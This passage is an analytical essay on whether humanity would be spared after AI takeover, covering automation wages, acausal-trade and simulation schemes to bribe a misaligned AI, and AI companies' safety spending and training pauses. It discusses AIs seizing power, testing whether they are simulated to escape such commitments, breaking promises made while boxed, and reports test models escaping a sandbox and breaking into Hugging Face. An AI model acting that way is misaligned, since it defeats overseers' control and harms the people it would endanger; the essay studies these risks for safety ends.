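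In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) derives a similar ceiling and estimates it in dollars. On tasks where an AI can fully replace a person, the wage can't exceed the rent on the chips needed to do the same work. If an hour of a person's work takes one hour on a chip that rents for $2, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Zhu's figures range from 5 cents to $10, depending on assumptions about the model and the worker. They are illustrations based on 2024–25 prices and are probably too low for a world of full automation. If a $2 chip-hour could replace a skilled worker, firms would compete for chips and push up the rent until manufacturers caught up with demand.

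Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If workers' share falls from 60 percent to 40 percent while output per worker doubles, the average wage rises by a third. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also find that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied, but that once labour's share is low enough, reducing it further lowers wages. Their theory assumes that doubling labour and capital doubles output, which would no longer be true if land became the limit.

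People would do better if some essential work still needed them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential kind of physical work needed people, labour could keep a constant share of output, so wages would grow with the economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that labour's share will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise. It also warns that even if the share stayed high, that could be only because a few top entertainers earned enormous sums. If AI could do every job, a strong preference for human-made goods might be the only thing that kept ordinary people's share from collapsing.

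### Owning the land

If wages fell too low to live on, people would depend on what they owned or what others gave them. Ownership is very uneven, with about a quarter of Americans having no wealth or being in debt overall. Trammell notes that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. Where most income comes from investments, people who save a larger share of their income also grow steadily richer relative to others. If someone's wealth grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the economy, it would halve relative to the economy about every 70 years. After a few centuries, they might be richer in most respects but unable to afford the rent on a field.

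Smith suggests two remedies in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. Governments could redistribute the income from AI or reserve enough natural resources for people. He thinks that banning data centres now would badly hurt the US economy, but that limiting the resources devoted to AI makes sense in the long run. Data centres already use more than 7 percent of US electricity.

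A fixed payment would buy less food as land prices rose, so redistribution would have to grow with the economy. Reserved land would keep feeding people whatever happened to prices. But if land stayed scarce, the reserve would become more valuable to everyone else as the economy grew, and they would be more tempted to repeal the laws protecting it.

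## Trade as a reason to spare humanity

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone offered it something in return. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates rely more on such trades than on the AI's own kindness. People could not offer their labour in exchange, because an AI could do the same work with fewer resources. The offer would have to come from aliens the AI meets later, another AI, or a civilization so distant that the AI can only reason about it.

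### Aliens as buyers

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (2022) argues against most hopes of this kind, but he takes one fairly seriously. An AI that killed everyone might first scan their brains and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who would buy them. The scans would take up so little room that even a slim chance of finding a buyer would be reason enough to store them. Friendly aliens might then give the scanned people a small region of space to live in.

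An AI would have no commercial reason to keep human bodies alive unless its customers would pay more for people who had never died. Some might pay more. David Matolcsi, who wants to reward merciful AIs through simulations, would pay ten planets to an AI that left people alone on Earth, with a deduction for anyone it killed while taking over. He would pay only two planets for scanned people living in a virtual world.

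Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens, the potential customers, are probably at least 100 million light years away, since Earth would otherwise belong to them already. If they and the AI started towards each other now at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by only 0.0012 percent a year would halve the value of a payment that far off more than 800 times, so only an extraordinarily patient AI would give up anything for it.

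Soares doesn't find the prospect very comforting. Humanity would have lost everything else it could have had, and the buyers might not be kind. They might want human minds for their own purposes, or reshape people to suit their tastes.

### Trading without contact

In acausal trade, the two sides never meet. Suppose Ann and Ben live on islands with no boats or post between them, and each has one plot of land. Ann wants the world to contain lighthouses and Ben wants it to contain gardens. Ann's plot has room for one lighthouse or three gardens, while Ben's has room for one garden or three lighthouses. If each builds what they want, the world will have one lighthouse and one garden, but if each builds what the other wants, it will have three of each.

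Ann does even better if she builds a lighthouse while Ben builds three, so she needs a reason not to cheat. She has one if Ben understands her well enough to predict what she will do, and builds lighthouses only if he predicts that she will build gardens. Ben needs the same kind of reason not to cheat, so each has to know how the other thinks, though neither has to see the other's island.

Two minds can cooperate by inspecting each other's code, at least in a simple setting. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a 2014 paper in which MIRI researchers wrote programs that could read one another's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperated only if it could prove that its opponent would cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

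Soares warns that people misread such results as evidence that clever agents are generous. If Ben would build lighthouses whatever Ann did, she would gain nothing by planting gardens. Soares compares a partner like Ben to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and expects a superintelligence to take whatever such a partner offers and give nothing back. Humans are in the same position if they build a powerful AI without being able to tell how it will behave.

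### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi thinks that other humans could do the paying. His proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* has three steps:

1. A civilization that has kept control of its own AI simulates many societies that are about to build theirs. The simulations have to fool only a young AI, one just clever enough to take over its world. If computers cannot manage that, the civilization can use real planets under a false sky.
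2. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building a rival AI, otherwise leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.
3. The simulators give an AI that complies ten planets in the real universe. One that doesn't comply can expect, at best, a computer to run on.

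Let p be the probability that a young AI gives to being in one of these simulations, and suppose it values every planet equally. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets if the world is simulated and loses one if the world is real. Sparing Earth is worthwhile when

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

The value of p depends on how often civilizations succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose humans keep control of AI in 1 percent of worlds like ours, and each civilization that succeeds simulates ten takeovers. For every 99 real AIs that take over, there are then ten simulated ones, so p is 10/109, just above the threshold. Each successful civilization gives away 100 planets. It could instead run one simulation and give all 100 planets to the AI in it. That would lower p to 1 percent, but the larger reward would make up for it.

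For an AI that only counts planets, the number of simulations therefore makes no difference. It compares the number of planets humans offer, multiplied by the chance that humans succeed, with the number it gives up if they fail. Soares concluded that the simulations add nothing to the argument and that Matolcsi is really proposing an ordinary acausal trade. Matolcsi largely agreed, but he would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason this way and might be more persuaded by the idea that most AIs in its position are simulated.

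### Where the idea came from

After his 2007 message-board post, Rolf Nelson developed the idea in a series of blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In his version, Alice and Bob each offer to build an AI. One would build a friendly AI, and the other would mistakenly build one that cares only about its own reward. Nobody knows who would build which, so they flip a coin to decide who goes ahead.

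Say Alice is the competent one. Before the coin lands, she announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will create the AI that Bob would have built and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won. If that AI tries to seize everything, the friendly AI will switch it off. Bob's AI would get a reward of 1 by ignoring people's interests and 0.999 by giving them reasonable freedom. When it starts running, it cannot tell who won. If it thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that Alice did, it does better by letting people live freely.

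Nelson's AI complies mainly to avoid being switched off, whereas Matolcsi's complies to earn planets. The difference matters because Soares expects a superintelligence to ignore threats, since giving in to them encourages others to make more. Matolcsi therefore wants every AI in his simulations, including those that refuse the deal, to be better off for having existed.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called the general idea "anthropic capture": an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to please whoever might be running it. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), he looked for fallback methods that would be easier to implement than giving an AI ideal values. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, described the creative use of acausal trade as one way to improve the odds if nobody had solved the AI control problem in time.

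### Are there enough payers?

The humans making Matolcsi's proposed offer would live in worlds where humanity kept control of AI, so the offer is worth little if there are hardly any such worlds. Soares considers this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in a different branch of reality. Humanity may therefore keep control of AI in other branches even if it loses control in this one.

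Soares points out that giving humanity a 50 percent chance of survival doesn't imply that it survives in half the branches. A doctor may be 50 percent sure that an infection will respond to a drug because she doesn't know which strain the patient has. If it is the resistant strain, the drug will fail almost every time. Similarly, if controlling AI is far beyond present-day humanity's abilities, people with the same skills and institutions will fail in nearly every branch.

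He considers a case in which humanity would have needed 75 lucky coin flips to succeed. Humanity would then survive in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³ of them. Since a civilization can reach at most about 10²³ stars, the survivors would have to trade away more or less everything to get a single star for the people who died.

Matolcsi thinks this is much too pessimistic. A war over Taiwan could halt chip production, or a country could legalize genetic enhancement and raise a more capable generation. He also argues that Soares's figure is hard to reconcile with working on AI safety at all. Another participant illustrated this by supposing that Soares's career lowers the risk of a takeover by just one part in ten billion. Quantum chance influenced whether he was born, so a tiny amount of luck must be able to change the risk by about that much, which is far more than one part in 2⁷⁵.

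Soares replied that he had chosen 75 flips because at that point survivors no longer have enough to trade for a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He was thinking mainly of people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. He thinks 75 flips starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, because different people would have been born. He guessed that people in 2024 would need more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

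Going further back produces more survivors, but they have less in common with the people they would be rescuing and more doomed populations to choose from. Matolcsi accepts both points, but replies that the ratio of successful worlds to failed ones is what matters. If that ratio is low, the survivors can offer more.

How much more depends on what the AI gives up. One planet is almost nothing, but Matolcsi acknowledges that the real sacrifice may be the delay to the AI's expansion. If a month's delay loses an AI one ten-billionth of its resources, and the survivors have about as much as the AI does, they would have to pay at least the following:

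| Share of worlds in which humans succeed | Share of its resources each successful civilization must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About a billionth |
| 1 in 1,000 | A ten-millionth |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 10% |

Matolcsi thinks people would readily contribute a ten-millionth, which is enough if humans succeed in at least one world in a thousand. If they succeed in only one in a billion, he agrees that a trade to keep people physically alive becomes difficult. The AI gives up the same small amount in every row of the table, but whoever compensates it may have to give up a large part of what they own.

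### Would the AI accept?

Soares also doubted that the survivors would know what to offer the AIs. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and survivors would struggle to work out which of them had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answers that simulators would see what each AI wanted. If they simulated a realistic mixture of AIs, each kind's share of what the survivors give would match its share of the Earths that need saving. For example, if 1 percent of AIs want obelisks, they would receive 1 percent of the goods and be responsible for 1 percent of those Earths.

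Soares then objected that the simulators couldn't produce a realistic mixture. They would be guessing at the histories of dead civilizations, and nearly all their guesses would be about AIs that had never existed. Matolcsi proposed a bet, and while the two were settling the terms, Soares gave up this objection. The simulators could wait until real aliens nearby were about to build a dangerous AI and use that AI as their example. An AI that couldn't tell a guess from reality would also still have reason to take the deal.

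But Soares thought this turned the proposal back into a sale to aliens. The simulators could introduce themselves instead of hiding, and offer the AI a star for its creators, plus another star as profit. Matolcsi agreed that buying people's freedom this way was worth doing, but still wanted to run simulations as well, so that an AI with no aliens in reach would have a reason to behave.

Matolcsi wouldn't give ten planets to an AI that planned to torture anyone on them. He would look for a substitute, and suggests that an AI that mainly wanted to hunt foxes might accept 30 planets with robot foxes instead of ten with real ones. He thinks no acceptable deal would be possible with some AIs.

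An AI might also detect the simulation. Soares suggests that it could set itself a problem whose answer is easy to check but takes enormous computing power to find, such as factoring a very large number. If the answer were correct, something in the AI's world must have had that much power. Matolcsi's rules forbid such tests before the AI has bound itself. His simulators could also interfere with its sensors and even its reasoning, though he has moral doubts about tampering with its thoughts.

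A patient AI could try to get round these rules by keeping people alive until it knew more and then deciding. That would break the agreement, since the simulators reward only an AI that commits while it is still uncertain. Waiting would also be of limited use to the AI. Once it had moved into space, it would already have accepted the early delay, and killing everyone would gain it little more than one planet and its sunlight. Even a weak reason could then be enough for it to spare people, but Matolcsi's planets would no longer provide one if the AI had concluded by then that its world was real.

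Parties other than humans might make the AI a better offer. One commenter noted that an AI that had conquered its universe could also run simulations, to reassure young AIs that killing people was safe. Matolcsi expects humans to outbid it, because some people would give many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one to gain one. Soares imagines an AI elsewhere offering two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Bostrom writes in *AI creation and the cosmic host* that there are probably beings far more powerful than humans, perhaps including simulators. If he is right, a young AI would also have to consider what they might want. Matolcsi thinks a successful humanity would still be the most obvious candidate for a simulator, because it has a clear motive for simulating this moment in history.

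The offer would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI would lose part of its reward for each person it killed, but losing a few planets wouldn't deter it from a massacre that made it more likely to win control of the universe.

### Would the payers pay?

So far, the appeal to trade only applies the tiny-fraction argument to the civilization trading with the AI instead of to the AI itself. That civilization could spare ten planets, but it would have other uses for them, and its own people would already be safe.

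Soares doubts that the trade would be worthwhile. He guesses that one large universe full of flourishing people is more than twice as good as two that are half the size, so survivors would do better to use all their resources in their own universe. He also thinks kind civilizations would help wherever their resources could do the most good, which is unlikely to be in a universe that belongs to a hostile AI. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay wasn't sure it was worth saving a distant Earth when the survivors could recreate one nearby.

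Matolcsi found this baffling from people who warn parents that AI will probably kill their children. If they believed that, he argued, they should be willing to promise a billionth of humanity's future resources to reduce the danger, or else admit that the children are an afterthought to them. The accusation is unfair to anyone who thinks the scheme wouldn't work, but it is harder to answer for someone who thinks it would and still prefers to use those resources for something else.

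His better point is that not everyone has to agree. He calculates that if the people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them could together provide a hundred-millionth of it. As in the example of the shareholder and her donkey sanctuary, this works only if the survivors divide their resources before spending them.

Those 80 people would also have to keep their word. Matolcsi worries that a million years after surviving, he might no longer feel the fear that led him to make the promise, and might see the deal as a waste of ten good planets. A commenter compared him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys, which is one cent for someone with a million dollars.

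The commenter disagreed, arguing that an adult barely notices a cent because he has already bought what he most needs. Future people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have linear preferences, and to them a hundred-millionth of the universe would be an enormous amount.

A young AI can't know which kind of people the survivors will be. If it thought they were 50 percent likely to keep the promise, the expected reward would fall from ten planets to five. The offer could still be worth taking, but the minimum chance of being in a simulation that would justify it would rise from one in eleven to one in six.

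Nelson suggested in 2007 that people promise in advance to carry out whichever scheme a future friendly AI judged best, as long as it took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. By 2012 he was less sure that anyone would follow through. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists the possibility that nobody bothers to run the simulations, even though they would take few resources. People might also find the most convenient way to satisfy the letter of their promise, or decide that creating simulated minds for this purpose was unethical.

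### Bargains between superintelligences

If several AIs shared power after a takeover, one of them might care about people and compensate the others for sparing humanity. This requires much less guesswork than trading with distant civilizations, because the AIs could negotiate directly. Even an AI with modest power could make such a deal if sparing humanity took few resources. Suppose one AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and wants humanity to live, while the rest belong to AIs that don't care either way. If sparing Earth would take a ten-billionth of their combined resources, the first AI could fully compensate the others with a hundred-millionth of its own share.

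The AIs would still need to trust one another. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two of them could jointly build a third, check its design together, and hand over power to it in small steps until it could enforce their agreement. If the third AI's merged goals were the sum of the first two AIs' goals, weighted by their power, and those goals were linear in resources, it would devote everything to whichever use scored highest, and the weaker AI might get nothing. The weaker AI would therefore have no reason to agree unless the third AI guaranteed it at least as much as it could get alone.

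Parties with different values can often do better by trading than by relying on a guarantee. If one AI cares mostly about Earth and its neighbourhood and another about distant galaxies, each can give up what matters less to it. Toby Ord calls such exchanges "moral trade" when they arise from different moral beliefs, as when a vegetarian agrees to give to a friend's favourite charity if the friend stops eating meat. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether such trades could produce a very good future even if few people have the right values, and treats threats as a serious obstacle.

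An AI that pays to protect people reveals that harming them would harm its interests. A rival could then demand payment for leaving humans unharmed. Soares expects advanced agents to refuse all such demands, which would leave nobody with a reason to make them. But this deterrent works only if the rival can predict the refusal and does so correctly.

Even very clever superintelligences could end up in a fight that leaves both sides worse off. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knows at the time and still turn out badly. Suppose an AI can make a threat that has a 90 percent chance of winning it ten planets and a 10 percent chance of starting a fight that loses it 50. The AI gains four planets on average by making the threat, but if the fight starts, people could be its first victims.

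### Offering AIs a share of the future

Before any takeover, humans could also promise an AI a small share of the future if it works honestly for them, or agree to release it if it promises them a share.

In the second arrangement, the human has to trust the AI. Soares imagines someone who has an AI locked in a box and will let it out in return for half the universe. The owner examines the AI, decides there is a 50 percent chance that it will keep the deal, and reasons that a quarter of the universe on average is better than what the next company's AI would leave. But the owner would release an AI that intended to cheat for the same reason, so an AI gains nothing by being honest unless the owner can tell honest AIs from dishonest ones.

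The If Anyone Builds It website compares this to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell which cars run should buy only if at least 80 percent of those on offer do, and salesmen who notice that he can't tell will bring out the broken ones. An AI could supply tools for checking its honesty, but the humans would then have to check the tools. A young AI might even make the promise sincerely and abandon it after becoming far more intelligent, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

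Soares adds that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to verify such a promise could probably use that knowledge to build an AI that didn't need bribing. An AI might also refuse the deal because it expects a better one from a later AI. One commenter imagines an AI that wants paperclips and refuses to give humans half the universe, knowing that a rival company will soon release an AI that wants staples. The two AIs can reason their way to an agreement in which the second fills three-quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples. Both do better than if the first had accepted the humans' terms.

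The first arrangement is more promising, because humans stay in charge and reward the AIs afterwards. The website accepts that weaker AIs may keep their deals. Matolcsi thinks people should reward AIs that help them with planets or even whole percentages of the universe. He would give an AI that chose not to scheme at least as much as one that took over and then handed back control.

Whether a small share is enough depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of taking over successfully and gets nothing if it fails. An AI with linear preferences, which values a share of the future in proportion to its size, would turn down an offer of 1 percent, because attempting a takeover would get it 10 percent on average. But an AI that needs only a single galaxy to fully satisfy its goals would get everything it wanted from that 1 percent. It should accept if it thinks people are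 more than 10 percent likely to keep the deal.

The AI would then be the one relying on a promise it couldn't enforce. It would have to predict whether people would give up a hundredth of the stars once they no longer feared it, and whether governments and companies that had never agreed to the deal would honour it.

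## Whether AI companies pay for safety

AI companies already have to decide how much to spend on safety. Applied to them, the tiny-fraction argument is that safety research, testing or a short delay costs so little compared with the money they have that they will pay for it. Some of them are very rich. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. The share sale brought in another $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026). A thousand extra safety researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the $131 billion.

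The argument ought to work better for AI companies than for a misaligned AI, because many people at these companies say they want the safety that the money would buy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He also said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

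Even an owner who cared only about money would have a reason to pay for safety. If a company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would wipe that out, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to its shareholders.

### What the safety tax includes

The safety tax consists of money, computing power, time and lost product quality. The money goes to researchers and outside testers, whom the largest companies can easily afford.

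Computing power is scarcer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Chip time used for a safety experiment isn't available for training a better model or answering customers. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for it. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, the total would rise by 2 percent.

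A company loses time when it delays a model's release to finish testing, or puts off training the next one until its security is better. Safety measures can also make a product worse. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus will sometimes block a medical student's harmless question, and the student may then try a rival's chatbot.

A company can choose, to some extent, what it gives up for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a lab that wants more computing power for safety research and can take it either from its customers or from its research on more capable models. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when future models arrive, while taking it from research delays those models.

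### Lead time as the measure of cost

Suppose a company three months ahead of its nearest rival waits six weeks before training its next model. The delay may cost it very little money, because its staff and chips can do other work in the meantime. But if the wait sets all its later work back by six weeks and the rival keeps going, the company loses about half its lead. Similarly, a newspaper that holds a story for a day to check the facts pays the reporter one more day's wages but may lose the scoop.

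Amodei measures cost this way too. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had put off the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead.

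A lead is valuable because so much money depends on it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that investment, the leading developers have to outpace their competitors and keep customers from moving to cheaper models. The salaries of safety staff are small compared with what a delay could cost. If a delay lowered the value of the $1 trillion company by 5 percent, its shareholders would lose $50 billion, five times what they would gain from a one-point drop in the risk of catastrophe.

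When AI progress speeds up, a company loses more of its lead with each week of delay. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Suppose a rival is six months behind and both companies then double their speed. The rival can cover the same ground in three months, so a six-week delay takes about half the lead instead of a quarter. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a pause will use up the largest share of a company's lead in the period when the company has the most reason to pause.

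### A cost that all would accept together

Two companies can both want a delay and both refuse to make it. Suppose two evenly matched companies are competing for a business worth $1 trillion, and there is a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe destroys it. If both wait six weeks to improve their safeguards, the chance falls to 8 percent. If only one waits, it falls to 9 percent, but the company that waits now has a 30 percent chance of winning the business instead of 50 percent. On average, each company can expect the following:

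| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | $460 billion | $273 billion |
| **Company races** | $637 billion | $450 billion |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. Each then expects $450 billion, although each would have expected $460 billion if both had waited. A competition between AIs over whether to spare Earth has the same structure.

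A law that made both companies wait would leave each of them $10 billion better off. Both would lose the same six weeks, so neither would fall behind the other. However, a company that secretly broke the law while its rival obeyed would gain $177 billion, so the law would need good inspectors or very large fines. It would also protect companies only against rivals that it covered. An American law that delayed companies by a year could use up their entire lead over Chinese developers.

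A company may also refuse to pause because it cares about safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that puts the chance of things going right at about 80 percent if it develops AI quickly and only 60 percent if somebody else does. Pausing would raise the first figure to 85 percent, but there would be a 50 percent chance that a less careful company overtook the one that paused. The overall chance of things going right would then fall to 72.5 percent. On these figures, a company that cared only about safety would keep going and ask for a law that slowed everyone.

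This reasoning is valid, but any company can use it, and each has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one. Another commenter on the post expects Amodei to think the risk would be very low, perhaps under 1 percent, if his company reached superintelligence first with him in charge. If the leaders of several companies each believe that their own company is the safest, most of them must be wrong, and none of them will slow down.

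### Promises of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Because this was a fixed amount, its share of the total would shrink as the company added computing power. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of it.

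In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to the same report, nobody had made clear whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years.

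Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Anthropic published a more recent and far lower figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third.

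This covers only one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety. A third of a budget is also different from a third of the chips, because much safety work consists of people thinking and reading. But Anthropic would be the company most likely to give safety a large share without a law requiring it, because its founders set it up for that purpose. Safety staff were also a small minority at the leading companies, according to Parmy Olson's rough headcounts.

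### Promises to stop, and actual delays

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, attributes the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reads the filing for Anthropic's share sale to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

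Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training later that year. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on the newest models it was planning to release, for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin traces the decision to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking skills had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Then internal tests on 7 August gave such strong results that OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down.

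Three months later Anthropic announced its six-week delay, which Amodei described as a precaution and not a response to any incident. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety and security work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

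Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished the main training of one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it. The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, since a hundred engineers working on security aren't making the next model more capable.

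A company can time a single delay for when it would do the company little harm, but a standing promise to pause would bind it even if a rival were about to overtake it. Anthropic gave up its standing promise in February and was still willing to delay once in November. This is roughly how a company would behave if it took the risk seriously but would accept losing only some of its lead.

### Company positions on cheap rules

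If the main drawback of safety measures is falling behind rivals, companies should accept stricter measures under a law that also binds those rivals than they would adopt alone. Anthropic's position fits this well. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on more capable ones. Anthropic calls this an experiment. For the whole industry, its CEO, Amodei, recommends a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long.

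The wait is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, and he would let the government block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits if it complied with the law (quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

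OpenAI likewise prefers limits that apply to everyone. In a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on a petition by AI company employees, it said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help but developers could get round it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that stayed within the limit because it never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text poorly.

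Companies have had more mixed views of actual bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required anyone training a model that cost more than $100 million to write a safety plan and submit to audits. Writing a plan costs very little compared with $100 million. OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. SB 53, a lighter law passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

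OpenAI objected to SB 1047 mainly over speed and who should make the rules. Showing that a law has low compliance costs, as Claudia Wilson does for safety testing, therefore answers only some of companies' objections.

When companies do support a law, they may have other motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. A rule that costs every developer $1 million is trivial for Anthropic but would take a tenth of the budget of a start-up with $10 million, so a large company might welcome the rule because it hurts smaller competitors. This motive is more plausible for paperwork requirements than for Amodei's waiting period, which would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones and so would mostly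 affect the leading developers, including his own company.

Rules also need a way to check that everyone complies. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new model, and that the law forbid using the model for anything except safety tests for a fixed number of days afterwards. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log everything their chips do and let an independent auditor verify the totals, which could let a company that slowed down convince its rivals that it had.

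For now, the companies are mostly making their own safety arrangements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could help the three trust one another, but it would have little power over a member that decided to leave. President Trump has said he won't slow AI down.

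### The case that companies will pay

Defenders of the tiny-fraction argument can point out that companies already pay for some safety measures that no law requires. OpenAI accepted a 20 percent surcharge on its riskiest work and didn't ask customers to cover it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

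Some safety measures also bring in business. A company won't give an AI agent access to its files if the agent might delete them, so a developer that makes its agents more reliable can sell more of them. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

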